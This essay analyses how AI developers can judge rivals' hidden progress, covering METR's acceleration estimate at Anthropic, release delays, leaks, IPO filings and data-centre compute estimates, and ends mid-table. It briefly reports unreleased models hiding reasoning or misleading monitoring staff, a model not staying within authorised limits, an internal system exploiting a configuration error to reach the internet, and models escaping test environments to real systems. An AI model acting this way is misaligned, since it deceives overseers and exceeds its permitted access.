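METR interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees and met often with two of the company's researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Particularly sensitive topics were off limits in the interviews, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it free use of their models.

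Progress on Anthropic's index accelerated by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means the company had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

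The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the confidence interval, and 1.7 lies well inside it. The unreleased models matter more as evidence that the pace itself increased. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but the newer internal scores don't fit that account. A rival would plan differently in each case, since a single jump would give Anthropic a fixed advantage, while a faster pace would give it a growing one unless others had sped up too.

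METR's text, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. The company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice, and some growth rates had recently risen again. Most METR staff on the project settled on a doubling, but the team did not fully agree.

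Readers can't check much of this themselves. Under the agreement, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say whether redactions had affected the evidence for them, but Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and the detailed description of METR's data access, and its cuts kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

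Besides the worry about helping others go faster, McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat gives a second reason for the redactions: the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive. He called the decision a trade-off and said the company was still weighing it. Both reasons are plausible, and they apply most strongly to the information rivals need. To judge whether Anthropic will stay ahead, a competitor would have to know what is driving its progress and whether that can continue.

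Even the unredacted report could not have shown who was first, because it covered only Anthropic. METR had earlier worked with four developers' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but that work was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, not about which developer was ahead.

### What unnamed employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, citing more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal discussions. According to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, these people described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. They also said some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to staff monitoring them.

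Employees were debating what to do with future frontier models. Some wanted to keep them for internal use or offer them only to a limited group of companies and researchers, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Infobae notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced that it would stop releasing models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model secret doesn't make it safe, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases.

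Unnamed sources are hard to weigh, and employees who are alarmed about a model may overstate how capable it is. But the basic claim has independent support. METR saw scores for unreleased models at Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's own chart of its pretraining progress shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. The mathematician Levent Alpöge also presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with help from a research version of Claude. The communities that maintain Lean, a program for checking proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had verified it, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

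None of this shows which of the two companies is ahead. The published accounts of Axios's report give no scores on a shared test, and "far more capable" could mean a lead of two months or ten. A computer-checked proof is certainly correct, but the check doesn't show how much of the work the mathematician did or whether OpenAI's best model could have done the same. An executive at either company who read the report would learn that the rival had something better than its own released products, which was already a safe assumption.

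### Why some models wait longer than others

Safety testing accounts for some of the longest waits. OpenAI spent the months after GPT-4's training evaluating the model, trying to make it misbehave and adding safeguards. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think in December 2025 after delays for safety evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Testing can also lead a developer to cancel a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. The company says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, so its future delays may be longer.

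A second reason is security. Anthropic said Mythos Preview's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release, and offered it to about 50 partners through a closed programme called Project Glasswing. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* names Google and Microsoft among the partners. Both also train large models, so they may have been able to judge Anthropic's position better than a competitor outside the programme.

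Big Technology also asks whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for a shortage of computing power. A developer needs chips to answer customers' requests as well as to train models and run experiments. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing power to answer requests. A very large model needs more computing power for each answer, so a company with few spare chips may have to restrict access to it even if it is safe. Anthropic could have been concerned about both danger and a shortage of computing power, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the restricted release alone.

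Pauses are easy to misread because the public sees only that no new product has appeared, whether a company has postponed training or shelved a finished model. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal system used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Anthropic says it postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety. Postponing training delays the next model, so the company loses ground to its rivals, but a company that shelves a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, still has the model and everything it learned from building it.

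A company whose current product is selling well can wait for a better moment to release its next model, while one that is losing customers may rush. A developer that is ahead may therefore hold its models back longer than its rivals do, which would make its lead look smaller than it is.

### How unequal delays reverse a ranking

Two more invented developers, Ginkgo and Hazel, each improve their internal models by 15 index points a year, in steps of 5 points. Hazel reaches every level three months before Ginkgo, but takes six months to release each model, while Ginkgo takes one month.

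| Model's score | Hazel has it internally | Hazel releases it | Ginkgo has it internally | Ginkgo releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | January | July | April | May |
| 165 | May | November | August | September |
| 170 | September | March | December | January |

In October, Ginkgo's best released model scores 165 and Hazel's scores 160, so everyone outside the two companies would put Ginkgo first. But Hazel is using a model internally that scores 170, while Ginkgo has nothing above 165. Hazel is therefore ahead by 5 points, the same margin by which it appears to trail. Hazel never holds first place in public during this period, although it is never actually behind.

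When two developers improve at the same steady rate, the relationship is simple:

public lead = true lead − (own release delay − rival's release delay)

For Hazel this gives 3 − (6 − 1) = −2 months. The public order reverses whenever the leader's extra delay is longer than its true lead. At this pace a two-point lead amounts to less than two months, so two companies two points apart could swap places if their delays differed by only two months.

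Ginkgo could correct for this if it knew Hazel's delay. In October, Hazel's 160-point model has been on sale for three months. If Ginkgo knew that Hazel had finished the model six months before release, it could work out that the model was nine months old and that Hazel had probably gained about 11 points since. That would put Hazel at 171, close to the true figure. If Ginkgo instead assumed that Hazel's delay was one month, like its own, it would estimate 165 from the same public score and conclude that the two were level.

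A release delay hides more progress when progress is faster. A six-month delay hides 7.5 points at a rate of 15 points a year, and would hide 15 points at twice that rate, which is roughly the speedup METR found at Anthropic.

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out a whole cyberattack. A comparison of released models would have left out Mythos and given OpenAI a clear lead in both, although the true difference was small and depended on the kind of task.

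The same correction applies to companies that are further behind. DeepSeek said that month that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models. If it meant released models, V4 was further behind the best internal ones, by however long the American companies had been holding them back. DeepSeek might also have had a better unreleased model, which would reduce the gap.

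### Whether competition keeps delays short

Competition ought to limit how long developers hold back finished models, since a model earns nothing from customers until it is sold. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. That is about 21% a month, so a company that falls behind for a few months can lose a lot of business. In December 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 was beating GPT-5 on important benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff from other projects to improve ChatGPT.

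Some delays look short. METR published the summary of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, and OpenAI released the model 13 days later, on 9 July. The full delay was longer, because METR needed time to run the test, but nothing suggests that it approached GPT-4's seven months. OpenAI also moved quickly after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation.

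Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* repeats a fear from Axios's sources that executives will put profit before safety when they decide on releases. If the sources are right, delays that cost companies money will tend to get shorter. But GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence against a general rule, because OpenAI called off its scheduled release despite fierce competition. Anthropic's Model 2 also fits such a rule poorly. It remained unreleased for at least three months while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, when an impressive new product would have been especially valuable.

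To stay competitive, a company only has to sell a model that customers prefer to the alternatives. The argument from competition also assumes, wrongly, that this has to be the company's best model. Anthropic could release Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and keep Mythos Preview for its partners. A strong unreleased model is also worth money if it speeds up research, as METR believes Anthropic's models do. In that case, chips used to serve customers can't be used for that research, so competition becomes a reason to keep the best model in-house for longer.

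So competition probably limits how long a developer can go without releasing a new product, but it does much less to limit how far that product lags behind the developer's best internal model. Frequent releases are poor evidence of short delays. Hazel, for example, releases a model every four months, and each one is six months old on the day it comes out.

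## What leaks, staff moves, announcements and filings reveal

Ginkgo could have estimated Hazel's internal score if it had known how long Hazel kept its models before releasing them, but developers don't publish that figure. They learn about each other's unreleased work mostly from former employees, journalists, research papers, business partners, safety reports and stock-market filings. Some of this information appears months before a product is released, but it is incomplete, and much of it comes from people with a reason to slant it.

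### Staff, journalists and research papers

A researcher who joins a rival may know which methods worked, which failed and roughly how good the former employer's internal models are. California law generally prevents employers from banning such moves, though trade-secret law still forbids the researcher from passing on confidential information. Jacob Coxon did three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). There is no public evidence that he took any secrets. But someone who has worked at both companies can compare their pretraining, and colleagues at the second company can learn something just from what surprises a new hire.

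A departing researcher's knowledge of their company is current on the day they leave but is out of date within months. The people who leave are also unrepresentative of the staff. Some go because they think their company is falling behind, and others because they think it is moving too fast. Coxon left the AI industry altogether in September 2026, accusing both of his former employers of racing towards superintelligence.

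Journalists sometimes obtain documents well before the public does. Anthropic's draft prospectus circulated among investors, and Reuters and other outlets had seen it by 30 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That was almost four weeks before the public filing. Rivals could learn from the leak that Anthropic had spent $7.33 billion on computing and cloud capacity in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. But the public filing contained more disclosures about risk than the draft Reuters had seen, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Leaks about the models themselves are usually vaguer, because the sources describe what they have seen instead of handing over documents, as unnamed employees did when they spoke to Axios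 in November.

A research paper can describe a method in enough detail for a rival to copy it, but it usually appears long after the work was done. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. A rival who reads such a paper learns what DeepMind knew at least half a year earlier. A lack of papers is harder to interpret, since the company may have found something valuable or nothing at all. It is most revealing when it begins suddenly, as when physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission during the Second World War.

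### Shared suppliers, investors and customers

Rival developers also do business with each other. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, trains the Grok models and rents computing capacity to Anthropic. According to the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. SpaceXAI therefore knows without delay how much capacity it is supplying to a competitor.

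Other companies learn of such deals later, sometimes from the supplier's own filings. A competitor's prospectus disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic had published a prospectus itself, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The competitor was evidently SpaceX, which listed its shares in June. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports a widespread belief that these are SpaceX and Microsoft.

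Each partner sees only its own part of the business, so it will tend to underestimate the whole. Even adding up public announcements gives too low a total. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* found computing commitments of more than $180 billion in Anthropic's own announcements. The prospectus put the commitments made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, though some of the difference may come from contracts that Anthropic signed in between. Suppliers also see only what goes into a developer's work. SpaceXAI can count the processors it rents to Anthropic without knowing whether Anthropic is using them to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

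### System cards and risk reports

A system card normally comes out with the model it describes, so it rarely gives rivals early warning. Anthropic's risk reports are more useful to rivals because they also cover internal models. Anthropic made these reports mandatory in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 had finished training in July, so competitors learned within weeks about a model they could not test. They learned its approximate rank among Anthropic's models, which is far less informative than a score on a shared test.

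These reports concentrate on dangerous abilities, so a large advance in law or accounting might hardly appear in them. The company also decides what the public can read. In the table of contents of its first risk report, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with a note that it had been redacted. Reports that developers must give regulators may be fuller, but competitors don't normally see them.

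### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

A developer that seems to be ahead finds it easier to raise money, recruit researchers and win customers. But revealing how it got ahead makes it easier to copy, and revealing very dangerous abilities may attract regulation. The same company can therefore have reasons to overstate its progress to investors while understating it to a government, so outsiders can't correct for the bias by always adjusting in one direction.

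Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.5 from war (0.6 − 0.1) and B expects 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1). Any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting.

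Now suppose only A knows how strong it is, and B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.3. B expects 0.6 from war, so it will offer A at most 0.4, and A would rather fight. A would like to correct B's mistake, but saying "we are stronger than you think" achieves little, because a weak A would say the same to get a better offer. Fearon argues that private information would not be enough to cause a war if states could share it, but they can't, because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows.

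States can also have reasons to hide their strength. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, but Japan's military chiefs privately thought they had about a 50% chance if they attacked at once. Japan could hardly have shown Russia the plan of attack to prove this, because Russia could then have prepared for it.

Brendan Green and Austin Long examined when states reveal secret military capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), drawing on American capabilities against Soviet nuclear forces late in the Cold War. Revealing a capability can deter or impress an adversary, but it also gives the adversary a chance to find a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if the adversary would struggle to counter it, or if the state has others that could replace it.

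Rivals can counter an AI developer's advance by imitating it, so Green and Long's argument suggests that developers will show off results and conceal methods, and they largely do. OpenAI announced o1's abilities but said little about how it had trained the model. Anthropic let METR publish the size of its acceleration but removed most of the evidence about the causes. OpenAI's perplexity disclosure also left out the training compute behind each score. A developer with several unpublished advances risks less by revealing one, so an impressive demonstration may mean that it has something better in reserve.

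Outsiders often assume that a developer with a leading model would boast about it. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon, then still under evaluation, was almost certainly no match for Claude Opus 5.5, because otherwise people would have heard about it very loudly (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That inference is reasonable when a developer has announced a model and wants to sell it, but it would fail for a model like Model 2, which Anthropic had no plan to sell.

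### What is hard to fake

An announcement is evidence of a developer's strength to the extent that a weaker developer couldn't have made it, or would have been worse off for making it.

| Announcement | What a weaker developer would have to do to fake it | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| A model that anyone can test | Build an equally good model | Whether the developer has a better one |
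| A new proof that a computer has checked | Find the proof another way, for example with human mathematicians | How much the model contributed and how often it failed on other problems |
| Results from an outside evaluator with internal access | Deceive the evaluator | How rivals' internal models would score |
| A specific statement about past events in a prospectus | Risk lawsuits from investors | Anything the company left vague |
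| A claim about internal progress or a lead | Write the sentence | Almost everything |

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Juniper, an invented developer, has an internal model far better than its products. Juniper would claim to have such a model 90% of the time if it did and 80% of the time if it didn't, so hearing the claim should raise the rival's estimate only to 53%. Juniper would publish a major new proof 40% of the time if it had the model and 2% of the time if it didn't, so seeing a proof should raise the estimate from 50% to 95%. Seeing no proof should lower it only to 38%, because Juniper usually wouldn't publish one even if it had the model.

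In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). Outsiders can check part of this, because METR and Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos that spring. They can't check the lead in February, and Amodei probably couldn't either, since he would have needed to know what OpenAI had in-house at the time. GPT-5.5 came out in April and roughly matched Mythos at hacking. On that measure, Anthropic's lead lasted about two months at most, and less if OpenAI had been using GPT-5.5 before releasing it.

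### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its main part is a prospectus for investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and announced this in a few sentences that gave no price or number of shares. It made the S-1 public on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

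Anthropic's draft prospectus gave investors a fairly clear account of its strategy. In Mowshowitz's reading, the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails. The company described its model releases as continuous and overlapping, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, which drew on Reuters's reading of the draft. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A rival can infer that Anthropic nearly always has another model on the way and can't go long without selling a new one.

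Anthropic also acknowledged that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This describes a possible future, and competitors can learn nothing from it about the models Anthropic had in October.

The most useful disclosure for a competitor was when Anthropic would start training its next base model. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wrote that it had delayed the start of pretraining by over a month to protect the weights (the model's trained parameters) from theft. Hindustan Times called this a pause in training, which could suggest that Anthropic had interrupted a run already under way. Five weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the start had moved from November to January. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days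 and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took 38, so a run that begins in January might end between February and May, and OpenAI could plan around that window.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk seems to make an invented delay unlikely, but the filing doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November.

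In a September essay, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and some competitors might have concluded that Anthropic was about to do so. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and it stated in its S-1 that his call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down alone.

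Securities law both encourages and discourages disclosure. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor, or omits one that it needed to include. The company can be liable even if it did not intend to deceive. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says that disclosures the SEC has signed off on limit a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes.

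Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A cautious lawyer will list every conceivable danger, so a warning that something could happen is weak evidence that it is happening. A specific past event is more informative. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems from test environments, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Hindustan Times reports that these incidents were previously unknown.

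The same liability discourages companies from publishing precise figures about unreleased models. Investors can challenge every choice behind a published number, and US legal protection for companies' honest forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings. Publicity restrictions, known as the quiet period, also limit what companies say. Anthropic cited them when it declined to answer a columnist's questions about the filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An S-1 is therefore better evidence about money, contracts and past events than about the abilities of the best internal model.

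### Spying and copying

A developer can lose part of its lead without noticing. A rival might study the leader's published work, train on its models' outputs, hire its staff or steal its secrets, and the leader may see the effect only when the rival releases a better model than expected.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draw on American work. It calls this use of others' work "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation and theft, but also reading blog posts and hearing ideas at parties in San Francisco. On these figures, an American developer that judged its lead only by what Chinese companies could do independently would think it was about twice as long as it is.

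Some of these routes leave more traces than others. Distillation requires a large number of answers from the leader's model, so the leader may notice suspicious accounts in its records. It also works only on models that outsiders can access. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies waited another six months before each release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might hold or even widen. Theft does not depend on release, since a thief inside the company's network can take a model before it is released.

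Stolen weights would let a rival run the leader's current model almost at once, though they might not help it build the next one. Stolen training methods take longer to use but could speed up several generations of models.

Anthropic's prospectus warned that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to share data, CBS News reports. The company has since set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay to pretraining.

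Intruders can also get in through suppliers. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to an outside vendor's systems to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). That case became public, but a careful intruder would try to keep the breach secret.

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that a government can't be sure what an adversary has acquired through espionage or what it knows about the government's own capabilities. His example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. A developer that has found no sign of theft therefore has only weak evidence that none has occurred. A rival that spies successfully also learns how far ahead the leader is, while the leader still relies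 on an outdated estimate of the rival's position.

### How one informed outsider ranked the developers

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to combine such scraps of information in *My picture of the present in AI*, which describes the situation at the start of April 2026. He judged that AI was speeding up engineers most at Anthropic, second most at OpenAI, and much less at Google DeepMind than at either.

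Greenblatt thought that Anthropic's best internal models helped engineers more than OpenAI's did, and that Anthropic's staff were somewhat better at using them. He considered it possible that even Anthropic's public models were more useful for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. He judged Google's models substantially worse at coding, but noted that many people at Google DeepMind might be using Anthropic's models under a computing deal. So a company's place in his ranking doesn't necessarily reflect the quality of its own models.

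The differences he described also affect overall progress less than they might seem to. He estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also depends on other work and on computing power for experiments.

His estimate of the training compute behind Mythos shows how uncertain such figures are. He first guessed about 10²⁷ operations, then halved this after a rough calculation. Anthropic had the use of a data centre that could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. Greenblatt assumed that training took three months, used a third of the chips and got 30% of their theoretical speed:

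1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ operations

A commenter on the post made different assumptions about the chips and their use, and got 1.3 × 10²⁷, about two and a half times as much.

Greenblatt said that many of his claims were guesses, and he mostly gave neither arguments nor levels of confidence. His post is useful to a developer as a second opinion from someone with no product to sell, but it contains no new measurements of anyone's internal models. Its ranking was also soon outdated, since by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was alone at the top of Epoch's index.

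## What chips, power and buildings reveal

Greenblatt's estimate of the computing power behind Mythos began with the size of a data centre. Rivals can learn a fair amount about each other's hardware because a developer can hardly hide a building that draws as much electricity as a city, even if it keeps the model secret for months. Estimating a model's capability from that hardware takes several more steps, and each one adds error.

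### How outsiders measure a data centre

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI sites. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find the sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then study them in satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often gives their number and capacity, the buildings planned and the owner's name.

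Epoch measures a site by its IT power, which is the electricity that its computing hardware can draw, leaving out the cooling. When the researchers don't know which chips are inside, they work backwards from the heat:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. A building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

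The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans, yet a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips. When Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other equipment. This is more reliable, but companies seldom release chip counts and types.

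Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites in November 2026. A separate Epoch AI table lists their owners and users.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW |

San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so New Carlisle could easily have between 740 and 1,450 MW, and the true order of the three sites could be different. The ranking will also change as companies build. Epoch projects that Fairwater Wisconsin will be the largest in 2028, with 2,263 MW.

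Many sites are missing from the database. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Someone who added up a rival's known sites could miss a large part of its hardware.

Sales records can help account for computing capacity that overhead images have missed. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, so there are few suppliers to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Developers can also buy private estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis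 sells companies a data-centre model that draws on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### From megawatts to a training run

Suppose outsiders have found a site that belongs to Larch, an invented developer, and want to know how much compute went into Larch's latest model. They first convert the site's power into computing capacity, usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. A megawatt supports very roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents.

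| Step | Outsiders' estimate | Likely error in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the site, judged from its cooling equipment | 500 MW | Factor of 1.4 |
| Operations available, judged from the likely type of chip | 10²¹ a second | Factor of 1.3 |
| Share of the chips used for the training run | Half | Factor of 2 |
| Share of their theoretical speed that the chips reach | 30% | Factor of 1.3 |

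Only the factor of 1.4 comes from Epoch. The other three are assumptions for the sake of the example. If the run lasted 90 days, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. Independent errors partly cancel, and they combine like this:

combined factor = exp √((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.3)²) ≈ 2.4

So the true figure probably lies between 0.5 × 10²⁷ and 2.7 × 10²⁷, which is more than a fivefold range. Better satellite images would hardly narrow that range. Even if the outsiders knew the site's power exactly, the combined factor would still be 2.2, because most of the error comes from not knowing how Larch divides up its chips.

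Real developers are hard to assess for the same reason. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret. Ownership is a poor guide, since a site's owner may not be its user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch lists Anthropic as the user. Epoch's table lists no user for a site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, that had an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026.

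Even a developer with a site to itself needs some of the chips for customers and experiments, and these uses appear to take a growing share of computing spending, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A company could double its capacity and use all of the increase to serve customers.

Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per megawatt. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* calls Colossus 2 the largest site by computing capacity. Epoch found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates imply that computing per megawatt at the record-holding sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year. An outsider who thought a rival's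 chips were a year newer than they are would overestimate the rival's capacity by about that factor.

### Effective compute

Two developers can put the same number of operations into training and get models of very different quality. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises as researchers find better methods. Effective compute takes account of both:

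effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose Maple has the most compute of any developer. Larch has a quarter as much, but its algorithms are already as efficient as Maple's will be in a year. Which of the two is ahead depends on how much algorithmic efficiency improves in a year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Larch's effective compute, relative to Maple's |
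|---|---|
| 3-fold | ¼ × 3 = 0.75 |
| 6-fold | ¼ × 6 = 1.5 |
| 16-fold | ¼ × 16 = 4 |

Larch is behind in the top row and far ahead in the bottom one, and published estimates of the growth rate span this range. Even if outsiders had a perfect count of both companies' chips and knew that Larch's algorithms were exactly a year ahead, they couldn't tell which company was ahead overall. In practice, they wouldn't know the size of the algorithmic lead either.

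Training compute is only a loose guide to capability, as OpenAI's models show. Epoch's researchers concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, apparently because OpenAI did much more reinforcement learning and other post-training on a smaller base model. A rival that knew only how much compute each training run used would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable. A rival that watched only Anthropic's data centres could also have missed the company's acceleration in 2026, which METR did not attribute to faster growth in compute.

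### The chance of finding an undeclared site

Everything so far concerns sites that somebody has found. A developer that wants to rule out unknown rivals must also estimate how likely a large data centre is to go unnoticed. The best published work on this comes from researchers who study how governments could verify an agreement to limit AI development.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of four sizes. Their assessments are qualitative, and they cover specialised AI chips only.

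| H100-equivalents | Power | What someone would see from above | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
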